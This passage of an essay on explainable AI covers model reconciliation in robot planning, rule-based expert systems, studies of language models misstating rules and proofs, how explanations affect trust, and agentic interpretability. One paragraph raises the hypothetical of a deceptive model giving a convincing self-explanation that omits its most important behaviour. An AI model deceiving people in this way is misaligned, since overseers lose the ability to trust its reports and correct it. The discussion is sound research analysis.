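The left-hand side is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected picture, and the right-hand side is the cost of the best plan in that picture. When they are equal, the person can no longer think of a better plan.

Their example is a robot that has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The person expects only three steps and sees no reason for the tuck, because she doesn't know three things:

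- The robot can't move unless its arm is tucked in.
- The robot can't move unless it is crouching.
- Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch.

The first fact is enough, because once she knows it, the shortest plan she can think of also has four steps. The second alone would make things worse, since she would expect a separate crouching step and think the robot's plan must fail. The third alone would not explain the tuck to her.

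The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. If she knows the first fact and later learns the second, she will again think the plan is missing a step. Giving her the first and third facts together avoids this. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic, because it stays valid whichever remaining differences she learns about.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by the same team, tested the idea on people in a simulated rescue. In one study, 22 people explained a robot's routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Most listed every difference between the maps, but when the instructions asked for as little information as possible, most gave the smallest sufficient correction.

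In the other study, 27 people judged whether a robot's route was the best one and could ask for corrections to their map. The judgments of those who asked were mostly correct. The study had no comparison group without access to explanations, so it doesn't show how much the corrections helped. Most participants said they trusted the robot more by the end, but none of the routes was impossible, so the study couldn't test whether they would trust a robot with a bad plan.

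Participants also asked for an explanation in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best one on their own map. They lost points for wrong answers, which encouraged caution. But people may also need help seeing that a plan follows from what they already know.

The original method assumes that the robot knows exactly what the person believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes ways to relax this assumption, such as learning from users' feedback or assuming that the person has a simplified version of the robot's model. The system's model must still exist in a form that a program can compare with the person's. A program can compare the airline's cancellation rule in this way, but not whatever made the language model choose the conference over the fever.

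Reconciliation also changes the person's understanding to match the system's, which is the wrong correction if the system made the mistake. A customer who thinks she can cancel until the end of the next day needs to hear that the limit is 24 hours. The customer whose daughter has a fever already understands the policy. If the airline tells her that it recorded her reason as a change of plans, she can object, but this helps only if she can correct the record.

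### When rules become hard to follow

A short rule is easy to read, but the expert systems (rule-based programs) that companies adopted in the 1980s could become very large. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers, grew from several hundred rules to several thousand and became difficult to maintain. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of rules. The 45 rules that Sankar and colleagues wrote for three service desks form 990 pairs in which one rule might affect the other, while 1,000 rules would form 499,500. According to Chakraborti and colleagues, explanations in expert systems and later planners mostly helped experts debug them.

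Programs can still analyse rules that people can't easily follow. In a test by Handschuh and colleagues, automatic checks found every structural fault the researchers had planted, whatever the number of rules. Language models reviewed the same kind of material written as code or prompts. With 64 rules, they succeeded in only two or three of ten cases at finding a rule that could never apply.

A trace is shorter than the whole rule base, but it can still be too long for a customer. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and left them less satisfied. A language model could summarise the trace but might misstate it.

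Sarthou and Dussard (2026), in *Rethinking the role of LLMs*, show how easily a language model can misstate a rule. The rule says that a robot can grasp an object if, among other things, the object is within reach and the gripper opens wider than the part it has to hold. The language model's version leaves out reach and says that the robot's own "holding part" is wider than the object. It sounds like an explanation, but it confuses the robot with the object.

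Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *ProofTeller*. They gave nine language models verified proofs of 4 to 75 steps about cells, recipes and drone flights. The models tended to pick steps close to the conclusion as the most important, whereas people chose steps from throughout the proof.

Five people then rated short messages that four of the models and two graduate students had written from the proofs. The students' messages averaged 4.96 for faithfulness and the models' between 3.67 and 4.44. The models were fairly small or no longer recent, so current ones may do better. The ratings measure the quality of the messages, not whether readers understood the decisions.

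Using more of the proof did not always produce a better message. In another comparison, seven experts compared messages based on the full proof with messages based only on the facts and rules that the conclusion depended on. They preferred the full-proof message in 82.5% of drone cases but only 17.5% of biology cases. In biology, they preferred the message based on the shorter input in 45% of cases, and the rest were ties or had no majority.

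One way to avoid misstatements is to let the model write only the words around fixed content. Handschuh and colleagues describe an emergency alert generator in which a program fixed the official hazard term and supplied the facts. The term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99% of 120 alerts, compared with 45% when the same model translated freely. The airline could insert the rule and the recorded reason into its refusals in the same way. The customer would then see which reason the airline had used, even if it was the wrong one.

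### What rule-based explanations do for people

Even an accurate explanation may increase people's confidence more than their understanding. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI* (explainable AI), asked people to imagine having diabetes and using a program that advised them on insulin doses. Some received a rule with each piece of advice, for example that the program recommended a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have recommended a normal dose above 30. Others received examples of similar situations or no explanation.

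In an experiment with 45 people, those who saw rules explaining a program's advice were better at identifying which factor had decided it. They also felt they understood the program better than people without explanations did. But they were not significantly better at predicting its advice in new situations, and people's sense of understanding had almost no correlation with how well they predicted (r = −0.007).

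A second experiment used a program that was right two thirds of the time. Both kinds of explanation led people to follow its advice more often, including when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions. The effect of rules was barely significant (p = 0.049) and depended partly on excluding one participant. The groups were small, so the experiments could have missed a modest benefit.

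The explanations covered one decision at a time, and several participants wanted to know why a rule existed. The airline's customer might likewise learn that her booking is two hours too old but not why the limit is 24 hours. To predict the program's advice, people would also need to know how its rules fit together, and they can't learn that from a single trace.

Other studies find that rules tend to increase trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), rule-based explanations raised trust on five of six scales, compared with three for visual explanations and one for explanations in ordinary language. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) includes a study in which rules and examples each improved the joint performance of people and AI, with no significant difference between the two. Rules can therefore improve performance, but an increase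 in trust isn't evidence that they have done so.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) reports that misleading explanations sustained people's trust in wrong answers, especially when the explanations resembled expert communication. A neat trace with a policy rule and a genuine quotation looks much like expert communication, so a clerk might check it less carefully than a plain "no" from a chatbot.

Neither the insulin experiments nor the rescue studies involved a language model, so they can't show whether people notice when a system applies a correct rule to a misread message. Few studies seem to have tested this with users.

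### Letting the model explain itself

A different approach is to have the language model teach people how it works. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for this in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025). In agentic interpretability, the model talks with a person, tracks what they know and where they are confused, and volunteers explanations that help them understand it better. The researchers contrast this with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal workings.

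They compare the model to a good teacher, who adapts to the student. Such adaptation could help ordinary users, who can't interpret a diagram of a neural network. It might also convey concepts that people don't yet have, whereas a symbolic interface starts from existing human vocabulary. In their hypothetical example, a chess program invents a name for an unfamiliar idea and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. They want researchers to develop such methods now, while models are still mostly cooperative and people can keep up with them.

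Kim and colleagues raise the main objection to the method, which is that it depends on the model's cooperation. A deceptive model could give a convincing account that leaves out the behaviour people most need to know about. Kim and colleagues therefore consider inspective methods a better choice where safety is at stake. A cooperative model can also be wrong about how it works, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was when it described its addition as the method taught in school.

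Evaluation is difficult too, because the person's replies shape the explanation. Two clerks may have very different conversations with the same model, which makes it hard to repeat an experiment or isolate what helped. Unlike a trace, a conversation also doesn't produce a single explanation that everyone can examine. Kim and colleagues suggest the model could write a summary at the end, but the summary could be as unfaithful as the conversation.

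Sarthou and Dussard propose giving the language model a smaller role. A symbolic system would identify gaps in its knowledge, query the model to fill them, convert the answers into formal facts and check these for conflicts. The reasoning would then stay in a form that people can inspect. But a conflict check wouldn't have helped the customer with the sick child, because "change of plans" is consistent with everything in her booking record.

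Asking the model about that mistake could at least suggest what to test. Kim and colleagues propose that researchers question a model while altering its internal workings, and compare its explanations with what actually happens. A clerk can't alter the model's workings, but could ask it why it recorded the conference. If it answers that it uses the first reason a customer gives, the clerk can put the fever first, run the message several times, and see whether the recorded reason changes.
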